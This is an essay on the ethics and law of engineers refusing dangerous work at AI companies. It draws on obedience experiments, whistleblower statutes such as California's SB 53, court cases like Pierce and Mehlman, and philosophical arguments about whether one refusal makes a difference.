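In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. The man was an actor and received none. In Milgram's first study, 65% of the volunteers went to the highest voltage. In a later variation, each volunteer sat beside two actors posing as volunteers, who refused to continue partway through. Only 4 of the 40 real volunteers then went to the highest voltage.

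Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, ran a gentler test that also let people report wrongdoing. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of 149 students at the VU University in Amsterdam for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a sensory deprivation experiment in Rome in which all six participants had panicked and he had refused to let two of them stop. He said he wanted to repeat it in Amsterdam and asked the student to write a message persuading the named students to volunteer. The message had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb" and leave out the dangers. The experimenter then left the student alone for seven minutes with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting him to a research committee.

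Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and did not report the experimenter, 21 (14.1%) refused to write it but did not report him, and 14 (9.4%) reported him. Nine of those 14 had also written the message, so 123 students wrote it in all and 26 refused.

The researchers described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do. Only 3.6% said they would obey, while 64.5% said they would report him. They expected more of their fellow students to obey, but still only 18.8%.

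These results are a reason to be careful with blame. Many people are sure they would have stood up to Thiokol's managers, and most of the Amsterdam students were just as sure of themselves. The researchers also found no significant personality differences between the students who obeyed, refused and reported, although they cautioned that their sample might be too small to detect any. Those who obeyed were probably not unusually callous. The researchers still called the excuse that the experimenter had asked for it "self-serving", and wrote that people are responsible for their actions even under outside influence.

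The experiments cannot show what anybody's duty was, just as speeding past a school would not become acceptable if most drivers did it. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but the students were able to refuse. They could stop without penalty by saying no once, and some did. Milgram's variation also suggests that many people who obey when alone can refuse when others refuse with them. Lund made his final decision with three other managers, none of whom sided with the engineers. An engineer who expects such a meeting has good reason to find allies beforehand.

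The percentages themselves do not carry over to AI companies, because rates of obedience vary a lot with the set-up. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) ordered participants to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task, and only 30% obeyed throughout. The participants were students in Amsterdam, who earned €7 or course credit for a session of about 40 minutes. An engineer has far more to lose by refusing, but often has weeks to think about it and colleagues to consult.

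### Pressure on software engineers

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system and what they had done about them. They received 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022, from people who had been coding for 17 years on average, and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited through social media, message boards, a programming website and a developer meetup, so people with concerns to report were more likely to answer, and the results don't establish how common such concerns are. Most of the interviewees built "smart" systems, but only one worked for a large technology company at the time. The study is therefore better evidence of how pressure works than of how common it is at frontier AI companies.

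The respondents most often worried about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). They found narrow concerns easier to resolve than broad ones. When one engineer reported a possible error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, the company investigated and found a data entry mistake. Another engineer, at a payday lender, objected to the whole business but saw no use in raising this because he thought the founders would tell him to leave. O'Callahan's objection to the race towards superintelligence was also broad, and a memo could hardly have resolved it.

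Some engineers refused openly. One told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put hospital patients at risk with a rushed update, and the managers reconsidered. Others asked for a different project, which was easier for senior staff and at companies with plenty of other work. One respondent's employer had a rule that nobody had to work on military software.

A few respondents refused in secret. One, whose employer wanted software to get past spam filters, deliberately wrote a poor version, and another only pretended to do the task. Secret refusal protects the engineer's job, but it would be dangerous in AI safety work. If an engineer secretly neglects a filter that he thinks gives false reassurance, his colleagues will rely on a filter that doesn't work. An engineer who refuses openly at least lets them know the work hasn't been done.

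People who resisted faced real consequences. A manager threatened to fire an engineer who objected to a feature that could wrongly deny people flood insurance, and the engineer quit. He recalled being so upset by what an employer was asking him to do that he vomited in the car park before work. Another interviewee's director said that speaking up had more or less ended the interviewee's career in the aid sector. Friendly bosses also made objecting harder, but that kind of pressure does little to justify going along, because the engineer stands to lose only some goodwill.

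Money made a large difference. One engineer no longer needed his salary after a life insurance payment, and another's parents had promised to help if he lost his job. An interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, which depend on an employer, may have very little time to find another job before they must leave the country. He also said that when you have dependants, you can "talk yourself into" thinking you have no choice. Engineers may therefore sincerely report that they had no choice when they did have one.

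Organisations can make this better or worse. In Sukel's *How to Become an Ethical Engineer* (2026), the ethicist Jeffery Smith blames rigid hierarchies, performance targets that ignore ethics, and departments that do not talk to one another. Qin Zhu, who works on engineering ethics at Virginia Tech, calls the professional who decides independently of the organisation "an illusion", because responsibility is spread across the organisation. He is right that few engineers decide alone, but they still bear some of the responsibility, and so do the managers who create the pressure.

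### How much morality can ask

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people must prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. A salary matters less than a life, so on this principle an engineer who could save lives by resigning would have to resign, and resign again if the problem came up in her next job. Critics reply that this principle would leave people hardly any room for lives of their own. Most think people may give extra weight to their own interests but must still make some sacrifices for strangers.

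The demandingness objection concerns duties to help, but refusing is often a matter of not doing harm. A woman does not have to sell her house to pay for a stranger's operation, but she may not burn down the stranger's house to save her own. The objection is therefore strong against a duty to give up a career to stop somebody else's release, and weaker against a duty not to sign a false safety report.

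The contrast is less sharp when an engineer only adds slightly to a risk. People often impose small risks on others to earn a living, such as by driving to work, and we don't expect them to give up their income to avoid them. So what an engineer would lose by refusing matters more when her contribution is remote or the harm is unlikely than when she is approving something that could well kill people.

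One argument for disregarding what engineers would lose by refusing is that their employer imposes the loss. If a threat of dismissal cancelled the duty, a company could release its engineers from it by threatening them all, which sounds absurd. But threats do sometimes make it permissible to comply. A bank clerk may hand over money to an armed robber, who is then to blame for the loss, but may not shoot a customer on the robber's orders. Whether a threatened person may comply depends on how the harm she is told to do compares with the harm she faces. The case for disregarding the engineers' loss is stronger when they accepted a job that they knew involved pressure. Just as a lifeguard should expect cold water, someone paid to approve safety tests should expect managers to be impatient for the answer.

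### When others stay silent

The philosopher Liam Murphy argued that people need not make larger sacrifices to help others just because some people fail to do their part. Suppose five testers know that a model has failed an important safety test. If they all write to the board together, each risks a month of awkwardness at work. If four decide to keep quiet, the fifth would risk her job by writing alone. On Murphy's view, she is required to risk as much as she would have if all five had written, but no more.

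Murphy's view is hard to accept when the extra burden is small. If two adults come across two drowning children and one adult walks away, the other should not save one child and go home. The second child still needs help just as much. Likewise, when others stay silent, the remaining tester can be required to do more, up to a point. Murphy's principle is more convincing if being the only one to write would ruin her, because she would then suffer greatly for four other people's failure.

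Fair shares matter much less to the duty not to take part. If four testers sign a misleading report, the fifth has no better reason to sign it. Her share of the duty is to withhold her own signature, whatever the others do. Their signing affects her mainly by isolating her, which makes refusing riskier.

### Visas, debts and dependants

Kenyon argues that a person's duty to blow the whistle should rise with their privilege, because people with less power at work and in society tend to suffer worse for speaking up. She presents this mainly as a way to relieve the vulnerable of an unfair burden. De George's condition about reasonable risk already partly relieves them if it is applied to the particular person instead of a typical employee. Privilege is also only a rough guide to how much someone could lose. A highly paid AI researcher may have a visa that depends on her job, while a poorly paid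 colleague may have a partner with a secure income. It would be more accurate to let the duty vary with how much the person is likely to lose.

Personal circumstances can change what an engineer ought to do, as well as how much anyone should blame her. The clearest case is an engineer whose child would lose medical treatment if she lost her job. The child had no part in the decision and has interests that count in their own right, which could justify the engineer's staying on a project with a modest risk. Debts are harder to assess, because losing a home is a serious reason to keep a job but having to sell a second home is not. Losing a visa can mean losing a home, a school and a community in a few weeks, so it can weigh nearly as much as a dependant's needs. None of these reasons has a fixed weight, and a large enough danger to the public would outweigh all of them.

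They also affect how an engineer has to refuse. Someone who cannot afford to resign may still be able to ask for another project, decline to sign, or join colleagues in a written objection. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may be excused from resigning publicly but still be obliged to take at least one of these steps. Whether the law would protect her if she did is a separate question.

Duress is pressure so severe that it may justify or excuse a wrong. Criminal courts in England and the United States generally accept it only for threats of death or serious injury, so the threat of losing a job would not qualify. Moral standards can be more lenient. Suppose a manager threatens to dismiss the engineer with the sick child unless she approves a faulty model. If the fault is likely to cause only minor inconvenience, she may be justified in approving the model, though she should not lie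 about the fault. If the fault could kill people, approving the model would be wrong, but most people would blame her far less than the manager who threatened her.

An engineer who has only an excuse for her approval still has something to put right. Once the threat has passed or she has found another job, she should tell those at risk what she knows, because her approval may still be misleading them. Even McDonald, who had argued against the launch to the end, later alerted the Commission that the teleconference had taken place, according to the Online Ethics Center.

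## How far does the law protect an engineer who refuses?

An engineer who refuses may lose her job, and employment law determines whether she can get it back or win compensation. The law therefore affects how much she stands to lose by refusing. If a statute guaranteed her salary, she could hardly object that a duty to refuse would ruin her financially. But a lawful dismissal does not show that she was wrong to refuse.

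Most of the relevant laws protect people who report a danger, but fewer protect people who refuse to work on a dangerous system, and those usually require the work to be illegal. A tester who writes to a regulator and keeps testing can therefore have more legal protection than a colleague who quietly stops work. The distinction has some justification, because an employer can keep a project running while somebody investigates a report, whereas a right to refuse would require it to keep employing someone who will not do the work.

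### Employment at will

Almost everywhere in the United States, employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time, for any reason, unless a contract or a law forbids it. During the twentieth century, courts in many states made an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey surveyed these decisions before ruling.

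Courts had generally sided with employees who refused to do something illegal, but not with those who acted on their own view of a danger. California's highest court let a man sue after he refused to join a price-fixing scheme, and a New Jersey court did the same for an X-ray technician who refused to perform catheterizations she was not legally allowed to do. But a Colorado nurse lost after refusing to cut her staff's overtime, which she thought would put patients at risk, and a Pennsylvania salesman lost after warning his managers that a product was dangerous. Alabama's courts rejected the exception altogether, even for an employee who said her hospital had fired her for refusing to falsify medical records.

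Grace Pierce was a doctor who directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho. In the spring of 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety was in dispute. The team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Everyone except Pierce then decided to continue with the original formula, apparently on instructions from the marketing division. She told her supervisor that working on it would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it, and he took her off the project. She resigned in June, believing that the company meant to demote her.

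The court assumed, for its decision, that her employment ended only because of the dispute over loperamide. It ruled that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to do something that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from legislation, regulations or court decisions, and sometimes from a professional code of ethics, though probably not one that serves only the profession's interests.

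Pierce still lost, without a trial. The judges thought the oath's promise to "never do harm to anyone" was too general to forbid research that could not reach patients until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. She had conceded that the safety of saccharin was debatable and that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. The court feared "chaos" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project went on, a worry similar to Florman's about engineers. It added that employees may refuse work they believe is unethical but have no right to keep their jobs if they do.

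In dissent, Justice Pashman listed more specific medical codes, including the Declaration of Helsinki on experiments with human subjects, and thought Pierce should have had the chance to rely on them at trial. The majority answered that she had not relied on them.

The decision is discouraging for AI engineers, because they and their managers often dispute a risk that neither side can measure well. But the court relied heavily on the FDA's review, which came between Pierce's work and any patient, so that she "could not have harmed anyone" by continuing. American law has no general equivalent for AI models. An engineer who prepares a model for release may be taking the last step before the public can use it, which gives her a better argument than Pierce had. She would still need to name a public policy that the release violates.

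### A toxicologist who won

Myron Mehlman, Mobil's chief toxicologist, managed to name one. In September 1989 he gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary. By his account, one of them told him that their regular petrol contained 5.7 or 5.8% benzene, which can cause leukaemia, and that refitting the refinery would cost several hundred million dollars. Mehlman replied that they must reduce the benzene or stop selling the petrol. Mobil suspended him from his laboratory the morning after he got home and dismissed him that November, citing a conflict of interest over his wife's publishing company. Mobil's managers said they had known nothing of his remarks, and the Japanese manager denied giving him the figure. A jury awarded Mehlman about $6.9 million, roughly half of it in punitive damages.

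The same New Jersey court upheld the award in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998). The main source of public policy was a Japanese Petroleum Association guideline that limited benzene to less than 5%. The guideline was voluntary, but the association's members treated it as binding, and it matched a broad scientific consensus that Mobil did not contest. Two justices dissented, partly because they were not satisfied that a clear mandate existed in 1989.

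Mehlman had objected to a practice that nobody had ordered him to take part in, but the law he won under also covers refusal. New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a practice that the employee reasonably believes is incompatible with a clear mandate on public health or safety. The employee need not know the exact source of the mandate at the time. The Supreme Court of New Jersey cited two earlier cases of refusal. A pharmacist who refused to close a pharmacy on 4 July, and reported the plan to the state board, could sue because state rules and the pharmacists' code of ethics supported the refusal. A nurse who refused to give dialysis to a terminally ill patient could not sue because her objections were personal.

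Pierce and Mehlman were both senior experts who thought a product was unsafe, but Mehlman could point to a benzene limit the industry had already accepted. An AI engineer would struggle to find a similar limit, because each company sets its own and scientists agree far less about what makes a model too dangerous than they did about benzene. Mehlman also waited more than eight years between his dismissal and the final ruling, so even an engineer who expects to win needs money to live on in the meantime.

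### California's SB 53

SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its whistleblower rules apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who makes training run faster. O'Callahan, who worked on chip-design tools, probably would not have qualified either, even if he had worked in California.

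The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk", or that it has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A chatbot that drove users to suicide one at a time would fall outside the definition, however many died.

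The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists. Companies with revenues above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls the secure channel and the protection of internal reports a step forward but considers the law inadequate overall.

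An employer's motive for a dismissal can be very hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for covered employees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

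SB 53's whistleblower rules do not mention refusal, but they leave in place section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking a law or regulation. That section could protect some engineers who refuse to deploy a model, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing a model that has failed a certain test, and managers order the release anyway. An engineer could argue that helping would mean taking part in a violation of state law, so section 1102.5 protects her refusal. A court would have to accept each step, and the argument would be hard to make at a company whose framework promises little.

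### The federal bill

In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would cover many more people than SB 53, including current and former employees and contractors in any role, and a danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths to qualify. The bill would protect them for reporting a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. An employee who won her case could get her job back with twice the pay she had lost.

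The bill does not cover refusal. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but want Congress to amend it to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI. Federal employees already have similar protection. Even with this amendment, an engineer who refused to release a dangerous but lawful model would have no claim.

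Gitau and colleagues also object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger was real and that the company dealt with it badly. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. They also warn that the bill leaves out evaluators who test models for outside organisations, and does not protect the immigration status of employees whose visas depend on their jobs.

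Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California's rules may change as well. The office of one sponsor of a separate House package says it would replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones, as Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

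### The European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a general law from 2019, has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They may report inside the company, to a national authority or to the European Commission's AI Office. Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive also lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest.

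The directive protects a person only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there has been a breach, so a danger alone is not enough. A breach includes conduct that complies with the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. In practice, dangerous conduct is more likely to be unlawful in the EU than in the United States, because the AI Act requires frontier AI companies to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that releases a frontier model without adequate safeguards may be breaking the Act.

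The directive does not expressly protect employees who refuse work. But employees in most EU countries are better protected than Americans, because an employer generally needs a valid reason to dismiss them. Refusing a lawful instruction can be a valid reason, so how much this requirement helps an engineer depends on national courts.

### Contracts and shares

Engineers at AI companies also sign agreements that can penalize them for explaining a refusal. A confidentiality agreement restricts what they may reveal about the company's work. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals no secrets. Neither can force an engineer to keep working, but if she resigns over a danger and cannot say so, her resignation will have much less influence than it might have had.

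Companies can enforce such terms through employees' equity, meaning their stake in the company. Employees typically earn this equity over several years, and it is called "vested" once earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees in May 2024 that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers.

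In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, set up anonymous reporting channels, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed, but they did not ask for a right to decline work.

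OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later in 2024, and Anthropic promised that October that its non-disparagement terms would not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. Companies can withdraw such policies, but SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from making a protected report.

Unvested shares are a harder problem, since an engineer normally loses them when she leaves, and they may be worth more than her salary. Gitau and colleagues call the case law on them unsettled and want the federal bill to cover equity explicitly. Mehlman's case is somewhat encouraging, because the jury's award for his financial losses equals the sum of his economist's estimates, which included $875,000 for stock options that Mobil would probably have granted him in later years. But Mehlman had a valid claim, and an engineer whom the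 law does not protect can recover neither her shares nor her salary.

### Refusing to release a lawful model

Suppose a frontier AI company in California employs an engineer to test whether its models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. She finds a new model is better at this than the company expected. Her managers review the results, decide the safeguards are adequate and set a release date. The release breaks no law and complies with the company's published framework. She still thinks the release could cause a catastrophe, so she refuses to prepare the model for it, and her manager fires her for refusing.

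She would probably lose a public policy claim because, like Pierce, she disagrees with her employer about a debatable risk and cannot cite a rule that the release violates. Section 1102.5 does not help either, because nobody asked her to break the law. In New Jersey she could use a statute that explicitly covers refusal, but she would still need to cite something like the benzene guideline.

SB 53 covers the engineer because of her job. If she had reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe, and told her manager or the attorney general so before she refused, the law protects that report even though the release was lawful. It does not protect the refusal, which could also damage her case, since the company could argue that it would have dismissed anyone who turned down assigned work.

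If Congress passed the federal bill, she would be in much the same position, except that she would also need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Her managers would cite their review as evidence that it had responded appropriately.

In Paris, she would need reasonable grounds to think that the company had breached the AI Act. She might have them even if the release was lawful, for example if the test results gave her good reason to believe that the company had not done enough to reduce a systemic risk. The directive would then protect her report to the AI Office despite her mistake. She would have to rely on French employment law to protect her refusal. Under that law, the company must show a real and serious cause for dismissing her.

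In any of these places, she would be safer if she reported the danger in writing before refusing, and asked for other work instead of just stopping. If her manager agreed to move her, she would not have to refuse, so she could not be punished for refusing. If the company dismissed her after the report but before she had refused anything, it could not give a refusal as the reason.

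## If someone else will do the work, does one refusal make a difference?

Whether an engineer's refusal benefits anyone depends on what her employer does next, and employers often give the work to another engineer. If the system is deployed just the same, her refusal protects nobody, though she may still have a reason to avoid complicity.

### Glover's weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do the work in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he turned it down. Glover pointed out that hired killers and police torturers could use the same excuse, since somebody is always willing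 to do their work. Most people would not accept it from them, yet Glover thought it very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts mainly by their consequences.

Glover began with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Sometimes a contribution only looks small because the problem is large. Saving one life in a famine is just as worthwhile even if thousands of others can't be saved. Other contributions really are small, and Glover distinguished two kinds of threshold for them. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate either wins or loses and a surplus vote changes nothing. The other kind is the point at which people notice a difference. In a power shortage, leaving a heater on may prolong everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices, but the loss is real and grows with every extra heater.

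To show that losses too small to notice still count, Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they plan another raid but feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when a harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could perceive that fraction alone. He called this the principle of divisibility.

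The principle fits O'Callahan's worry about speeding up AI. If faster progress is harmful, it is harmful by degrees, so his minimal effect counts as a small harm instead of none. But the principle does not answer the weapons scientist's argument. If a 101st bandit is waiting outside the village to eat whatever the others leave, a bandit who leaves his beans alone saves no beans for the villagers.

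Another common reply is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Glover drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that this question gives no new answer once the act is fully described. It would be terrible if all scientists worked on chemical weapons, but this scientist is accepting a job that an equally able person would otherwise take. If everyone in his position did that, there would be no more weapons research than before. Some philosophers want to leave other people's behaviour out of the description. Glover answered that the question can then lead to disastrous advice, such as that one country in a nuclear stand-off should disarm alone.

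Glover had more hope for an argument from side effects, because "someone else will do it" covers only the work itself. A scientist who refuses can look for a more useful project, which another applicant might not have done. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues who know him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover called side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Refusals might spread in a similar way, since Milgram's volunteers were far more likely to stop when two others had refused beside them.

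Glover did not think side effects always count against taking the job. If an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work refused, it might influence nobody, and the consequences could then favour taking the job. So if only consequences matter, an engineer needs to know a good deal about her workplace to decide whether to refuse.

### George the chemist

Two years before Glover's paper, the English philosopher Bernard Williams described a scientist in much the same position. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children, and cannot find a job. An older chemist offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the research will continue without George, and that the next person in line would pursue it with more zeal.

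Williams thought that if only outcomes mattered, George should accept the job, and the question would be far too easy to answer. George's opposition to these weapons would count as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary, when it is part of what he stands for. Williams called this a loss of integrity. Glover replied that we can admire people who refuse on such grounds and still think they chose wrongly, because others may suffer when they keep their hands clean. Both views can hold even if the no-difference claim is true, and Williams's point is that George could still have a reason to refuse.

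George's research could matter enormously, so his problem is different from that of a voter whose ballot is one in millions. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) calls his problem pre-emption, meaning that if one person does not act, somebody else will do something similar with equivalent results. A voter's ballot has at least a small chance of deciding the election, but George's refusal has no chance of stopping the research, because the story stipulates that another chemist will take the job.

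Most AI engineers can't be certain that someone else will do the work if they refuse. In a footnote, Venkatesh considers the case where George is also unsure whether the other chemist will accept the job. George's refusal might then prevent the research. But the other chemist might do more dangerous work, and George might need the salary more, so these considerations could cancel out.

### Two gunmen

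Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that both men act wrongly because their acts together harm the victim. An act can therefore be wrong even if it makes no difference by itself. Two engineers who could each finish an unsafe release alone are in a similar position. If one refuses, the other can still do the work, but the release stops if both refuse.

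Parfit later withdrew this argument. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) concluded that the gunmen together act wrongly but that neither does so individually, in the sense of "wrongly" that depends only on what actually happens. He thought they could still deserve blame for other reasons. If neither knew about the other, each attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, so each was wrong to agree. This last point also applies to engineers who assure one another that everyone will go along with a release, because their assurances may be what makes it unstoppable.

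The draft also explains when one person should act in the hope that another will. If refusing costs nothing, an engineer should refuse even if there is only a slight chance that her colleague will too, because refusing alone does no harm. But refusing usually does cost something, and a lone refuser would lose her job without stopping anything. Let B be the value of stopping the release, C the cost of refusing, and p the probability that her colleague refuses. Measured in the same units, refusing has the better expected result when

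p × B > C.

If a catastrophe is at stake, an engineer's refusal may be justified even if it has only a small chance of preventing it, because the harm avoided could be so much greater than what she would lose by refusing. That chance would be higher if the colleague who would replace her promised to refuse too, so she should talk to him before deciding. This argument considers only consequences, and it assumes that the company has nobody else to ask.

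### Small contributions and spare capacity

The usual answer to someone who feels powerless is that a small chance of a large effect can matter as much as a certain small effect. The American philosopher Alastair Norcross applied this to chicken farming. In his example, producers respond only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then they breed 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each person who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference, so the expected effect is 25 fewer birds a year, the number one person eats.

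Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, showed what is wrong with Norcross's calculation. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that her purchase will not be number 18,001, so the expected effect of buying one shirt is close to zero. Norcross's calculation would be right only if she knew nothing about how Richard runs his business.

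A company with plenty of qualified staff has the same kind of buffer. If a release needs six engineers and fifteen could do the work, the first refusal probably won't delay it, so it would be wrong to credit that engineer with a fifteenth of what all fifteen could achieve by refusing together. If only six could do the work, any one of them could delay the release. An engineer who says she is replaceable should therefore be able to estimate how many people know her system and how long a newcomer would take to learn it.

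The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that buffers big enough to make one person's act pointless may make a group's efforts pointless too. At the company with fifteen engineers, ten would have to refuse before it ran short of staff. If only three are willing, they can't stop the release any more than one could. If ten are willing, each has a reason to refuse only if the other nine will, which puts them in the same position as Parfit's two engineers.

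Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that some contributions have no chance of making a difference. She adapts an example of Parfit's, in which 10,000 people each have a pint of water and 10,000 thirsty men are suffering in the desert. Any water the people pour into a cart will be shared equally among the men. One pint gives each man one extra drop, which does not change how he feels. Critics reply that if one more drop never helps, 10,000 drops cannot help either, which is absurd. Nefsky thinks this objection is an old paradox about vague words like "heap", which is a puzzle for everyone and does not prove her wrong.

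Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that someone can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. Many people vote with this in mind, and they need not think their ballot will decide the election. So she does not conclude that pouring in water for thirsty men is pointless. Fanciullo disputes her account in *What Is the Point of Helping?* If the men will feel exactly the same without the help, one can ask what it is for, and Nefsky's answer has to give helping some value besides the relief it brings.

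If Nefsky is right, the duty is more flexible than a ban. Her *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* compares Ms Lavish, who drives everywhere for fun and keeps an indoor swimming pool, with Ms Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Lavish's drives may produce exactly as much carbon dioxide as one of Green's. If the expected harm makes Lavish's drive wrong, Green's is wrong too, and if it doesn't, Lavish has done nothing wrong either. Nefsky thinks people must refrain enough of the time, so we can judge them only by their choices over a long period.

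That rule would suit engineers who speed up AI by small steps, because it would ask them to turn down some of this work over a career, but not all of it. It would be a strange rule for a release that might kill thousands of people. Nobody would excuse an engineer for preparing that release just because she had refused the previous three. A release also differs from the water cart because the engineer's work may be far from trivial, and the main doubt about her refusal is whether somebody else will do that work.

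### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an AI model has a hidden flaw that gives its release a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, or 10 expected deaths. An engineer who thinks the model is unsafe refuses to prepare it for release.

There is a 5% chance that the company cannot fill her post. In 20% of those cases it cancels the release, and in the rest it goes ahead without her on the original date. There is a 95% chance that someone equally good replaces her. The handover delays the release, and in 5% of these cases somebody uses the extra time to find and fix the flaw. Her refusal therefore prevents 0.575 expected deaths.

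Refusing can do more harm than good if the replacement is careless. Suppose the replacement makes a separate mistake that raises the original risk by a tenth, adding one expected death, and the delay doesn't reveal it. Since there is a 95% chance that a replacement takes over, refusing adds 0.95 expected deaths, which is more than it prevents.

| Effect of refusing | Calculation | Change in expected deaths |
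|---|---|---|
| Nobody fills the post and the company cancels | 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 | −0.1 |
| Someone takes over and the delay exposes the flaw | 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 | −0.475 |
| Total with an equally good replacement | | −0.575 |
| The replacement's carelessness adds risk | 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 | +0.95 |
| Total with a careless replacement | | +0.375 |

The company has a 95% chance of filling the engineer's post in both versions, yet her refusal protects people in one and endangers them in the other. Whether refusing helps therefore also depends on how good the replacement would be and what would happen during the handover. With these numbers, the refusal does net harm if the replacement raises the risk by more than about 6%. If the chance of finding the flaw were 10% instead of 5%, the refusal would prevent 1.05 expected deaths before counting the harm from a careless replacement, and would still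 do slightly more good than harm after counting it.

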